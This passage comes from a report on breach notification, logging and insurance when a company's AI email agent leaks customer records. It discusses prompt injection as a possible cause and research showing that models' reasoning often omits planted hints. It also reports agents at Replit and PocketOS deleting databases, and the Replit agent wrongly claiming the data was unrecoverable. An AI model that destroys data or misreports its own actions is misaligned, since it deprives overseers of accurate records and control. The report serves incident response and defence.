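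The European Parliament still has no position of its own. On 7 December 2026, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's negotiations had paused because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP. For now, companies have to meet the 72-hour deadline, apply the lower threshold and file separate reports.

#### More time

An extra day would help companies that discover a breach at a weekend. If the retailer's 96 hours had started with the Friday alert, they would have ended at 02:14 on Tuesday, 16 hours and 44 minutes after someone first read the alert. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), welcomed the change but said it would make very little difference for most companies, because the first report has to be brief and the detail comes later.

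The best argument for keeping the current deadline is that a company doesn't need four days to write a short notice it can complete later. HSF Kramer expects attacks by agents to move significantly faster than attacks by people, which makes a longer wait harder to justify.

#### A higher threshold

Regulators receive many notices about minor breaches, and a higher threshold would let them concentrate on the serious ones. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, support both the higher threshold and the longer deadline, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* (2026). Their support counts in the proposal's favour because they would receive less information under it.

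The objection is that nobody outside the company would check its assessment. The EDPB points out that a controller that notifies the regulator can currently get advice on whether to tell the people affected, and the regulator can order it to tell them. Under the proposal, a company that wrongly concludes that the risk isn't high would tell neither its customers nor the regulator, so the regulator couldn't correct the mistake. This matters more for agents than for stolen laptops, because regulators have seen few agent leaks and companies have little experience of judging how serious they are. The EDPB's planned lists would help if they cover agent leaks.

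#### One portal

A company may have to report a single incident to several authorities on different forms. According to slides published by the Council of the EU, companies may then report less, produce data that authorities can't compare, and spend time on forms that they could have spent containing the incident. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), a position paper from the technology industry's trade body, supports one portal for all the main EU regimes, including the AI Act. It also calls for one template and aligned deadlines, because the current deadlines force companies to file updates prematurely.

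The governments of the Netherlands, Italy, Germany, Spain, Sweden and France argued in a joint paper that a portal is an inadequate answer to rules that differ from one law to the next, according to comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026). They preferred an information point for companies and more uniform rules on what to report. The industry, on the other side of the dispute, also says that a portal alone is not enough. A bank using a single portal would still have to meet both a 4-hour and a 72-hour deadline.

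### What late notice has cost

A court overturned the largest fine connected with a missing breach notice about an AI product. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the payment details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, of about 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took the service offline and published an explanation four days later. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, found that OpenAI had not notified it of the breach.

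In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, but only a small part was for the missing notice. The rest was for other matters, including the legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data and the information given to users. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, so the case is poor evidence of what a missed notice costs. Even without the fine, the Garante was right that Article 33 requires a notice to the regulator and that a public blog post doesn't count as one.

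Fines for lateness alone have been much smaller. Twitter and Booking.com each paid less than €500,000. In the US, the hospital group Presence Health paid $475,000 in 2017 to settle a HIPAA case about late notices. It had lost paper operating-room schedules with details of 836 patients and took more than 100 days to tell the health department.

An Australian case shows more clearly what delay can cost, because the court penalised each failing separately. In October 2025 the Federal Court ordered Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million after a cyberattack exposed the data of more than 223,000 people. Of this, A$4.2 million was for poor security, A$800,000 for failing to assess the suspected breach properly and in time, and A$800,000 for notifying the regulator late. Slow handling accounted for more than a quarter of the total. A European regulator can also treat poor security and late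 notice as separate infringements, so the retailer could be fined for its unattended alert even if it gave notice on time.

Australian government agencies appear to be particularly slow to report data breaches. Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026) describes the security firm Adaca's analysis of almost 4,800 notifications made between 2022 and mid-2026. Agencies took 108 days on average to notify the regulator, compared with three days in 11 other industries. The article appeared after OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, a case discussed later.

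The article also reports some improvement. In the first half of 2026, 38.4% of breaches were reported within 10 days, up from 31.6% in 2025, and 18.6% took more than 30 days, down from 27.4% in 2024. These shares presumably cover agencies only, because they are hard to reconcile with a three-day average everywhere else. Adaca's founder, Lambros Photios, credits AI-powered detection, but the figures don't show what caused the change.

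It is also unclear when the 108 days begin. Photios says government agencies typically discover a breach only after 100 days, which suggests that most of the delay comes before anyone knows about the breach. If so, agencies may be reporting fairly quickly once they know, and a stricter notification deadline would do little to lower the average.

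## The notice and the logs it depends on

The retailer plans to send its first notice by 18:00 on Monday. No employee saw the email go out, so whoever writes the notice has to work from records.

Article 33(3) of the GDPR requires four things in a notice to the regulator. The company must describe the breach, including, where possible, the kinds of people and records involved and their approximate numbers. It must also name a contact, usually its data protection officer, state the likely consequences, and list the measures it has taken or plans to take. The notice to affected people under Article 34 must cover the same four points in clear and plain language, but it doesn't have to give numbers.

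### From the notice to the records

Apart from the contact, every item depends on records that somebody must have kept before anyone knew of the breach.

| What the company has to find out | Record that supplies it | What is different with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data leaked, and how many people that is | A copy of the attachment, or a list of the records in it | The agent may have compiled the file itself, so no original exists elsewhere |
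| Who received it | The mail server's delivery log and a list of the outside services the agent called | The model provider and other services may have received the data too |
| Why it happened | The trace, with the customer's message and the agent's instructions | The cause may be a sentence in an email, not a fault in a program |
| Whether it has stopped | The times when staff revoked keys and suspended the agent, and a search for similar emails | The agent may have repeated the mistake or kept the data in its memory |

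Article 33(3) doesn't list the recipient or the cause, but a company can't judge the likely consequences without them.

The EDPB's draft form has separate figures for people and records, because five kinds of data about 100 people and 100 kinds of data about five people carry different risks, even though both come to 500. The ICO's *How to guide* (2022) counts an email sent to 20 people as 20 records, but doesn't count the wrong recipients as people affected. Under the ICO's method, an agent that sends one customer's details to 20 strangers has leaked 20 records about one person.

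Other laws require different contents. California requires the title "Notice of Data Breach" and set headings such as "What Happened" and "What You Can Do". Because the file included driving licence numbers, any identity theft protection the retailer offers those customers must be free for at least 12 months. In Australia, the regulator and the people at risk get the same core information. *What to include in an eligible data breach statement*, from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, lists the organisation's contact details, a description of the breach, the kinds of information involved and the steps people should take.

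### Whether breach forms mention AI

The notification forms that regulators in the EU, the UK and Australia have published include no question about AI. The EDPB's draft form lists 23 kinds of incident, from ransomware to paper left in an insecure place, plus "other" and "to be determined". The retailer could plausibly choose "personal data sent by mistake", "incorrect access permissions" or "technical malfunction". It must also say whether the cause was internal or external and whether it was malicious or non-malicious, or say that it doesn't know yet.

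The UK and Australian forms fit an agent even less well. The 2022 version of the ICO's *Report a personal data breach* includes a question about whether the staff member involved had received data protection training in the last two years, with yes, no and don't know as the possible answers. The ICO also tells organisations, in its *Report a data breach online form*, to have details of any staff member involved ready. The training copy of the OAIC's *Notifiable Data Breach Form* gives malicious or criminal attack, system fault and human error as the options for the primary cause. A leak like the retailer's could arguably be any of the three.

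As a result, regulators can't count agent leaks from the boxes companies tick. The AEPD's *Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026) reports 518 notices in June 2026, 477 of them through its online form. In those 477, companies attributed 52 breaches to data sent by mistake, 18 to technical incidents and 201 to unauthorised access to an information system. Any of those figures could include agent leaks. The Spanish case that the agency described in September as its first involving an agent presumably stood out because the affected organisation mentioned the agent in its own words.

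In *Contribution to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Template*, the Paris lawyer Tfeyl (2026) proposes new options for data disclosed in an AI system's output, attacks on a model and access through prompt injection. Tfeyl also wants a field to record whether the event is a serious incident under the AI Act. A yes-or-no question about whether an AI system was involved would probably produce better figures. A company usually knows on the first day that its agent sent the email, but it may need weeks to find out whether somebody planted an instruction.

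Some critics already think the draft form is too long. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, counts 126 fields (some of the numbered rows are only headings) and says they go well beyond the four categories in Article 33(3). It warns that companies will fill in details early and then have to correct them. Craddock (2026), in *Comments on the EDPB Template [2026] for personal data breach notification*, objects that the fields for the timeline, the root cause and the systems involved are mandatory, although companies often don't know the answers in the first days. A company can mark its notice as incomplete, but those three fields have no "to be determined" option, so the company would have to type that in. According to DLA Piper (2026), national regulators don't have to adopt the form, though most probably will.

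Even if the form has no question about AI, the root cause and systems fields are hard to complete accurately without mentioning the agent. A notice that described an email as "sent by mistake" without mentioning that software had chosen the attachment would be misleading.

### What a trace has to hold

The AEPD recommends logging the information an agent processes at each stage of its reasoning, the sources it consults and the services it uses, with both inputs and outputs. To let a company repeat a decision later, it also suggests keeping the settings that control randomness in the model. For a breach notice, a useful trace would hold:

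- **Versions** of the agent's software, its model and its standing instructions, since an update can change how the agent behaves.
- **Identity**, meaning the account and key the agent used and the person or process it was working for.
- **Instructions**, including the task, any user's prompts and any scheduled job that started the work.
- **Material read**, with a reference to each email, record, web page or memory entry, so that investigators can look for planted instructions.
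- **Tool calls**, with what the agent sent to each program and what came back, including calls that failed or that a safeguard blocked.
- **Recipients** of everything that left the company, including the model provider, with a copy or fingerprint of each attachment.
- **Times**, all in one time zone.
- **Human approvals**, with the approver's name and what was on the screen at the time.

The last two are easy to get wrong. The retailer's email left at 02:10 on Friday in Madrid, which is usually 17:10 on Thursday in California. If the vendor keeps its logs in California time, a careless reader could date the leak to the wrong day. An approval is weak evidence of human review if the employee saw only the text of the reply and not the attachment.

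A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. If a file found later has the fingerprint recorded in the trace, it is the same file. The trace can therefore identify the attachment without containing 12,000 people's details, provided the company keeps the file somewhere else.

### Why ordinary access logs fall short

Suppose the retailer had let its agent work through a support employee's account. The database log would show that the employee opened 12,000 customer records shortly after 2 a.m. on a Friday. An investigator might suspect a dishonest employee or a stolen password, and the EDPB's draft form has an option for an employee's abuse of access privileges. The employee could probably show that they were asleep at that hour. But if the agent had opened the records during working hours, while the employee was also using the account, the investigator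 might not be able to tell their actions apart from the log.

Giving the agent its own account fixes that problem but leaves others. The database log shows what the agent read, but not which message led it to look. The mail server log shows what left by email, but not what the agent sent to the model provider. To follow one task across these systems, investigators need every system to record the same task number in its log entries. Otherwise they must match events by time, which is unreliable when an agent handles dozens of emails at once.

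The software may also fail to log what it did. In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without the usual audit log entry if the user asked it not to link to the file. Microsoft fixed the flaw the following month. A company that searched its logs before then could have concluded in good faith that Copilot hadn't opened a document when it had.

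### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

If investigators ask the agent why it attached the file, the model generates a new answer from the question and whatever records are still available to it. The model may not have access to the original decision, but it can produce a plausible explanation either way.

A breach notice could be wrong if it relies on an agent's own account of the incident. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the coding company Replit when the agent deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives. According to the agent's reply, the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. A company that relied on such a reply would have reported a temporary loss of data as permanent.

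The reasoning a model writes while it works is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, but it can also be incomplete. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old now, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But if a model's reasoning doesn't mention a planted instruction, that is clearly poor evidence that there wasn't one. An attacker can also tell the model not to mention the instruction.

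The agent's explanation is a useful lead, but the retailer should base the notice on records made by other software, such as the mail server, the database and the program that carries out the agent's tool calls. The agent shouldn't be able to edit these records. If the agent's reasoning mentions a one-page order summary but the mail server's log shows a file with 12,000 rows, the retailer should report the file.

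### Which logging duties bind, and from when

Three articles of the GDPR, which have applied since May 2018, are hard to comply with without logs, though no article expressly requires companies to keep them. Article 5(2) requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it follows the data protection principles. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. Article 33(5) is the most specific. It requires the controller to record the facts, effects and remedial action for every breach, in enough detail for the regulator to check compliance. The Irish regulator fined Twitter partly for not keeping an adequate record.

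The GDPR is less precise about logging than the EU's directive on police data from the same year. That directive requires logs that show when and why someone consulted or disclosed data and, as far as possible, who did it and who received the data. Under the GDPR, companies have to decide for themselves what logging is appropriate for an agent.

The AI Act's logging rules cover only systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

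These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. HSF Kramer notes that in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to defer some of the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package separate from the data protection proposals. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Older systems generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

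The retailer's support agent probably isn't high-risk, so the AI Act won't require a trace even after 2027. An agent that screens job applicants will probably need logs, but Article 12 is mainly about spotting risks and monitoring how the system works. It doesn't list recipients or attachments among the things to log, so a provider could comply and still be unable to reconstruct a leak.

Other rules set more specific logging duties for some companies. An EU regulation made under NIS2 lists the security events that cloud companies and certain other digital providers must log, and it may cover the retailer's vendor. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to make digital products that can record access to data and changes to it, where that is relevant to the product's risks. HIPAA requires healthcare organisations to record and examine activity in systems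 that hold electronic patient data. The card industry's security standard requires companies to keep logs for 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available.

### Voluntary standards and agent identifiers

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the data that software produces about its own operation. Its conventions for AI include names for the agent, the model that the company requested, the model that generated the response, and each tool call. If the retailer, the vendor and the model firm all use these names, investigators can combine the three companies' records more easily.

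The conventions grew out of performance monitoring, and their defaults reflect that. Software that follows them leaves out prompts, tool inputs and tool results unless it is configured to record them, because these may be sensitive or very large. A company that keeps the defaults may learn that its agent called the email tool at 02:10 and that the call took half a second, but not what the agent sent or to whom. The conventions also don't specify how long a company keeps a trace or how it prevents tampering. As of early 2026, the project still labelled them as in development.

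In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations could identify AI agents, control their permissions and link their actions to a person's authorisation. The centre also raised the question of how to log an agent's actions so that nobody can alter the record or plausibly deny the actions. The paper proposes a project and sets no requirements.

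Part of the technology already exists. A 2020 internet standard for exchanging access tokens lets one token name both the person a program is acting for and the program itself. A database that records both names can separate an employee's searches from those of the employee's agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on similar login standards. It describes a delegation token, issued by the user, that identifies the user and the agent and limits what the agent may do.

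*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that outsiders could use to look up information such as its past incidents. This would help an affected organisation that finds a stranger's agent in its logs, but it would be of little use against an attacker, who has good reason to leave the identifier out or copy someone else's. Identifiers are easier to enforce inside a single company, where the same people run the agent and the database.

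### When the trace is itself a risk

A complete trace of the retailer's agent would contain customers' emails, order histories and, on that Friday, a working database key. In January 2025 researchers at Wiz found an open database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. Ordinary logs can cause the same problem. In 2024 the Irish regulator fined Meta €91 million for storing user passwords in readable form on its internal systems and for failing to notify and document the breach.

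Recording everything an agent reads in case of a future breach is hard to reconcile with the GDPR, which allows a company to keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. The AEPD adds that logs can become a profile of the employees who use an agent. It advises companies to record only what traceability and security require, replace names with codes, and set an expiry date for the logs. Coded data is still personal data under the GDPR if the company can link it back to a person, as the AEPD explains in its June breach report.

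These aims conflict less than they seem, because a breach notice needs some parts of the trace much more than others. The times, recipients, record numbers and file fingerprints are enough to establish whose data leaked and who received it. The full text of prompts and emails mainly helps to explain why the leak happened. A company could therefore keep those details for a year and the full text for 30 days. If it discovers a leak after six months, it can still notify the right people, though it may never learn whether someone manipulated the agent. That risk may justify keeping the text longer for an agent that reads strangers' emails and can send files.

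#### Redaction

Software can remove passwords and keys before it writes the trace. It should leave a label that identifies each key, because investigators need to know which one leaked. Personal details are harder to remove safely. A filter that deletes every name and address may delete the recipient's address, and one that removes unusual text could delete the planted instruction. Storing a reference to the original email is often better than storing a second copy, provided the mail system keeps the email for at least as long as the trace is kept.

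#### Fewer copies

The AEPD suggests a selective "no log" policy for components that several business processes share. The model, for example, would record only the source and type of each request, while each business process kept the content in its own log. This avoids storing everyone's prompts in one place, but the company's own trace may then be the only copy. A retailer that has paid its model provider to retain nothing can't get any missing prompts from that provider after a leak.

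#### Separate access

The people who run the support desk don't normally need to read complete traces. A small security team can hold access instead, with each use logged. The agent should have no access to the trace store, because a planted instruction could make it search old traces for keys.

#### Preservation once an incident starts

Short log retention becomes dangerous once a company suspects a breach, because automatic deletion will destroy evidence while people are still discussing the alert. The first person to confirm the retailer's alert should be able to stop deletion at the retailer and ask the vendor and the model firm to do the same. This hold on deletion should also cover the agent's instructions, permissions and memory, since an engineer may change them within the hour while trying to fix the problem. HSF Kramer advises taking particular care with evidence of an agent's activity,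 because tracing that activity to an identifiable operator may help the victim recover its losses.

A hold can still be too broad. In May 2025 a US court hearing copyright claims ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. The obligation to keep new logs lasted until September. The retailer can limit its hold to the agent, the key and the days in question, and record when the hold will end. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data a company needs for legal claims, but the exception doesn't cover records unrelated to the incident.

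#### Outside AI services

Traces are long, and investigators will want to use an AI model to read them. If they paste the retailer's trace into an outside service, they may disclose the customer data and the key again, to a company that has no contract to handle them and may be in another country. HSF Kramer recommends deciding how to handle this before an incident. When Hugging Face analysed the July 2026 intrusion, it first tried commercial services, but their safety filters blocked the material. It then used an openly downloadable model on its own servers, so the credentials in the evidence stayed there.

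A planted instruction can also affect the model that analyses it, so that model should have no tools for sending messages or changing files.

### The retailer's first notice

Assume again that the retailer is established in Spain and revoked the key at 10:00 on Monday. At the same time, it suspended the agent's outgoing email and stopped all automatic deletion of logs. By 18:00 its notice to the AEPD could contain the following.

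| Item | What the retailer reports | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Event | At 02:10 on Friday, an AI agent that answers customers' emails sent one customer a file of customer records and a working database key | Known, from the sent message |
| People and data | 12,000 customers: 7,000 in Spain, 3,000 in the UK and 2,000 in California. Names, email addresses and order histories, plus driving licence numbers for 900 of the Californians | Known, from the attachment |
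| Recipient | One customer, whom the retailer has asked to delete the file | Identity known; whether the customer opened or forwarded the file unknown |
| Others who may be affected | Up to 188,000 more customers in the database that the key opened | Estimated, as a maximum |
| Use of the key | The retailer is comparing the database's records with the trace | Unknown |
| Cause | The agent could attach customer files without a person's approval. The retailer is checking the customer's message for planted instructions | Permission known; reason for this attachment unknown |
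| Similar emails | The retailer is searching everything the agent sent over the weekend | Unknown |
| Discovery | Automated alert at 02:14 on Friday, first read at 09:30 on Monday because nobody was on duty | Known |
| Likely consequences | Identity fraud for the 900; convincing scam emails that quote real orders for the rest | Estimated |
| Measures | Key revoked, outgoing email suspended and logs preserved at 10:00 on Monday | Known |
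| Telling customers | A warning to the 900 is in preparation. The retailer will decide about the others after checking the key | Planned |

The retailer would mark this as an initial notice. That is common in Spain, where 149 of the 292 new notices submitted through the AEPD's form in June 2026 were initial rather than complete. The retailer would send the ICO much the same notice, with 3,000 as the number of people in the file. To answer the question about staff training, it could explain that no employee sent the email and describe the training of the people who set up the agent.

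The EDPB's draft form has only one box for the time of awareness, so the retailer would have to put the other time in the general comments on the timeline. The draft also has a box for the reasons for late notice, but its display condition is reversed, so the box would appear only while the 72 hours are still running.

The retailer should choose its words carefully, because other authorities and customers may later compare their notices with this one. Chatzitheodorou warns in *Four clocks, one incident* that the first filing may become the official factual record against which people judge every later filing. Writing "The agent made an error" would commit the retailer to an explanation before anyone had read the trace. "We have no evidence that anyone used the key" would be true at 18:00 on Monday, but misleading if nobody had finished looking for that evidence.

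The notice should not include the trace. The ICO tells organisations not to include the personal data involved, and Bitkom worries that detailed descriptions of systems and weaknesses could create a security risk. The retailer can instead offer to show the regulator the relevant extracts.

The warning to the 900 people can be much shorter and can leave out the agent's version number. It could tell them that the retailer's automated email assistant sent their name, email address, order history and driving licence number to another customer on Friday, and that the retailer has asked that customer to delete the file but can't yet confirm the deletion. It should give them a support address that reaches a person, not the agent, and advise them to distrust any message that quotes their past orders and asks for money or a password.

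## What insurers cover and what they require

The retailer needs lawyers and investigators on Monday, before it sends its first notice. Insurance may pay for them, but only if the leak fits the policy's definitions and the retailer follows the insurer's procedure. Insurers wrote many of those definitions with intruders in mind, and as far as is known, nobody broke into the retailer's systems.

### Which policy pays for what

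A business usually holds several policies, and each covers a different kind of loss.

| Policy | What it usually pays for after a data leak | Who would claim on it in the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Investigators, lawyers, notices, call lines, dealing with regulators, and claims by the people affected | The retailer |
| Professional liability, also called errors and omissions (E&O) | Clients' losses from a faulty service or product | The vendor, if the retailer sues it |
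| General liability | Injury, property damage and some privacy claims | Probably nobody, because of exclusions |
| Directors' and officers' liability (D&O) | Claims against managers | The retailer's managers, if investors say they hid the risks of the agent |

Cyber policies often cover regulators' fines only where the law allows it, and many European countries don't allow it or leave the question open. The retailer should therefore expect its policy to pay for a lawyer to deal with the AEPD, but not for a fine.

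Insurers are reluctant to say publicly which policy covers which AI loss. In a September 2026 report, the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM named an AI-related data breach as one of four losses that fall under different policies. Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that they did not specify which part of a company's insurance would cover each loss.

General liability insurance pays for some claims over publishing private material, so it once seemed that it might cover leaks. In 2014 a New York trial court held that Sony's insurers did not have to defend the company against claims over the theft of PlayStation users' data, because the policy covered only publication by Sony itself. Two years later a federal appeals court required an insurer to defend Portal Healthcare, which had accidentally left patients' records where a web search could find them. A leak caused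 by an agent emailing out a file looks more like Portal's accidental exposure than the theft from Sony.

That argument now helps few companies. In May 2014 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced CG 21 06, an exclusion for claims over the disclosure of personal or confidential information, including the costs of notices and investigations. Companies with that form in their policies lost this cover long before any insurer wrote an exclusion for AI.

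### Whether a leak counts if nobody broke in

Cyber policies pay when a defined event occurs, and the definitions differ between policies. The insurer Beazley's US policy form (2021) provides breach response services after an "actual or reasonably suspected data breach or security breach". It defines a data breach to include unauthorised disclosure of personal information, and a security breach as a failure of computer security to prevent events such as unauthorised access or infection with malicious code.

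The retailer's email fits the first definition well. It is doubtful that it fits the second, because the agent used its own login and had permission to attach files, so no security control failed. If a policy has only the second definition, the retailer may not be covered for its agent's mistake.

One policy can use the broad definition for some costs and the narrow one for others. Beazley's *Insured Policy Schedule* (2026), a UK policy on the British Kendo Association's website, pays for recovering data only if the cost is the direct result of a security breach. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) reports that a coding agent at PocketOS, a software firm, deleted the firm's production databases in April 2026. Under Beazley's wording, a company like PocketOS might not recover the cost of rebuilding a database its agent had wiped, though it might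 recover the cost of notifying customers if the agent had emailed out their records.

#### What "unauthorised" means

The retailer let the agent send attachments, but the better reading is that this didn't authorise it to send 12,000 people's records to one customer. An insurer could argue that it did. However, companies also let employees send email, and an employee's misdirected message is an ordinary cyber claim under policies that cover accidental disclosure.

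The insurer's argument is stronger where the policy requires unauthorised access. In 2015 New York's highest court considered a policy that covered the fraudulent entry of data into a computer system. Universal American, a health insurer, had lost more than $18 million to false claims that healthcare providers submitted through its system. The court held that the policy covered break-ins by hackers and not false content entered by authorised users. A court that took the same approach would probably find that an AI agent's access was authorised, even if the agent used it badly.

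Some policies define unauthorised access to include using a system in an unauthorised manner. The retailer could claim cover under that wording by arguing that nobody authorised this use of the mail system. An insurer would answer that this reading turns every software error into a security breach.

#### Employee, vendor or system error

A policy's insured people normally include directors and staff but not software, so cover written for a "rogue employee" doesn't clearly extend to an agent doing an employee's work. This is a limited problem for the retailer, because it is claiming for its own loss and doesn't need the agent to be an insured person.

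Treating the agent as a vendor is more promising, since an outside company runs it. Many policies cover data that a supplier holds for the policyholder. Beazley's UK policy also covers business lost through a security breach or system failure at certain suppliers, but that part pays for interrupted trade, and the retailer's agent kept answering emails all weekend. Cover for the policyholder's own system failures has the same limit, because it usually pays when systems stop, and an agent that leaks data may still be running normally.

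A company that uses AI agents is best served by a policy that plainly defines a data breach to include accidental disclosure by any means, without requiring a security failure. Such a policy pays whether the agent most resembles an employee, a vendor or a faulty program.

If the customer's email contained a planted instruction, an outsider used the retailer's agent to get data they had no right to, which looks much more like unauthorised use. That would make the breach worse but strengthen the retailer's claim under a policy that requires an intrusion. The retailer's investigators should look for the cause without regard to its effect on the claim, and the company should avoid telling the insurer it was an attack until the investigators have read the trace.

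### How insurers are excluding AI

ISO's parent company, Verisk, released three optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a US association of insurance agents, describes them:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", the part of general liability insurance that includes privacy claims.
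- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from separate policies for products and completed work.

Their shared definition of generative AI is broad. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines it as a trained system "with the ability to create content or responses". A support agent built on a language model clearly qualifies. The exclusion also applies to any injury "arising out of" such a system, a phrase US courts often read broadly.

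For a data leak, though, these forms may change little. CG 35 08 doesn't affect privacy claims. The other two do, but CG 21 06 had already removed that cover for many companies. The new forms matter more to a company whose chatbot defames someone or gives dangerous advice.

The insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion in 2025 that goes much further. It excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", as quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion also applies to a company's own AI procedures and its failure to spot content that somebody else made with AI.

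Berkley designed that exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies, so it wouldn't directly affect the retailer's cyber cover. But if the vendor's E&O policy contains it, the vendor may have no insurance when the retailer sues, and a small vendor may be unable to pay from its own funds. A retailer choosing a vendor should ask to see the AI wording in the vendor's policy as well as the contract's liability cap.

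AIG and Great American have asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which summarises a Financial Times report from November 2025. AIG told Illinois regulators that claims involving generative AI would probably increase. It said at the time that it had no plans to use the exclusions, so its filing suggests caution rather than a change in its policies.

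Nobody seems to know how many insurers use the new exclusions. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's forms immediately. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Testudo gains if businesses fear losing their existing cover, so Lam's answer deserves more weight.

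Erin Kenneally makes a similar claim in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), saying that insurers remove AI cover faster than they add it. Her company sells underwriters the evidence to price AI risks, so she too has an interest in the outcome. She may be right, but we can't tell from the number of exclusions filed, because insurers don't have to put an approved exclusion in any policy.

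### How insurers are adding AI cover

*RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) describes a September 2026 report in which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a research organisation, sorted US insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that cover them and those whose policies don't mention them. The last group was the largest. A company with such a policy may well be covered for an agent's leak, but a dispute is more likely because coverage depends on the policy's ordinary definitions.

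Insurers that mention AI often cover less than their announcements suggest. In March 2024, Coalition extended "security failure or data breach" to include an "AI security event", in which AI caused a computer security failure (Coalition, 2024). An attack carried out with AI therefore counts, but the wording doesn't clearly apply when an agent sends the wrong file with a valid login, since the AI must still have caused a security failure. The company would then have to rely on the policy's ordinary definition of data breach. Coalition also calls absolute AI exclusions "a ticking time bomb", but it competes with the insurers that sell policies with those exclusions.

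Beazley confirmed AI wording for its cyber and technology E&O policies on 17 September 2026. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) says that the wording addresses risks the policies already covered, so it clarifies existing cover without extending it. *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover* (Rosanes, 2026) notes that the wording deals with attackers' use of AI and leaves questions open about the client's own AI.

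Eight days later Beazley announced two additions that do concern a client's own AI, according to that week's *Markets/Coverages* in Insurance Journal (2026). One protects a company that shuts down its own malfunctioning AI system before it causes serious harm. The other supports a company that faces an investigation or fine after unintentionally misusing AI. The retailer loses business when it suspends its agent, so the first addition could remove a reason to keep a faulty agent running. The second could fill a gap in older policy wordings. Beazley's standard definition of a breach notice law covers notices about personal information that an unauthorised person accessed or may have accessed, and a report to an AI regulator about a malfunction doesn't clearly qualify.

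#### Policies written for AI failures

Specialist policies base coverage on what the AI did, so the policyholder doesn't have to prove an intrusion. Munich Re insures companies that develop or deploy AI against several kinds of failure, including privacy violations, according to Hinton's account of the RAND report. Testudo's planned policy would cover liability for accidentally disclosing protected information in an AI system's output. That is close to the retailer's case, although a liability policy may pay customers' claims without paying for notices or investigators. Testudo said it would not yet insure companies that sell AI products as a service, so the retailer could apply but its vendor probably couldn't.

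Armilla, which arranges AI insurance backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, has paired its policy with a cyber policy from Chaucer. Business Insurance's *Product combines coverage to target cyber, tech and AI-related liabilities* reports cyber limits of $10 million and AI limits of at least $25 million. Chaucer's policy is the main one for breaches and outages, and Armilla's covers losses from an agent's actions "where no cyber event has occurred".

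Until investigators know why an agent leaked data, insurers with unrelated policies could each wait for the other to pay. This pairing addresses that problem with guidelines, agreed in advance, for dividing claims. A buyer should still check which policy pays while the cause is unknown, and whether an accidental disclosure counts as a "cyber event".

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched in 2025, combines insurance with a standard for agents called AIUC-1. The standard addresses areas including privacy, security and accountability, and AIUC uses audits against it to decide what to insure and at what price. The hope is that insurers will reward safer agents with cheaper cover, as they did for building owners who installed sprinklers. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that insurance can help govern AI. Trout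 finished the research before joining AIUC as a fellow.

AIUC has reason to make the standard strict, because lax audits would lead to claims, but also to keep it easy to pass, because it wants customers. There is too little public claims experience to tell which incentive has the greater effect, or whether certified agents leak less data than others.

### What insurers require

#### Prompt notice

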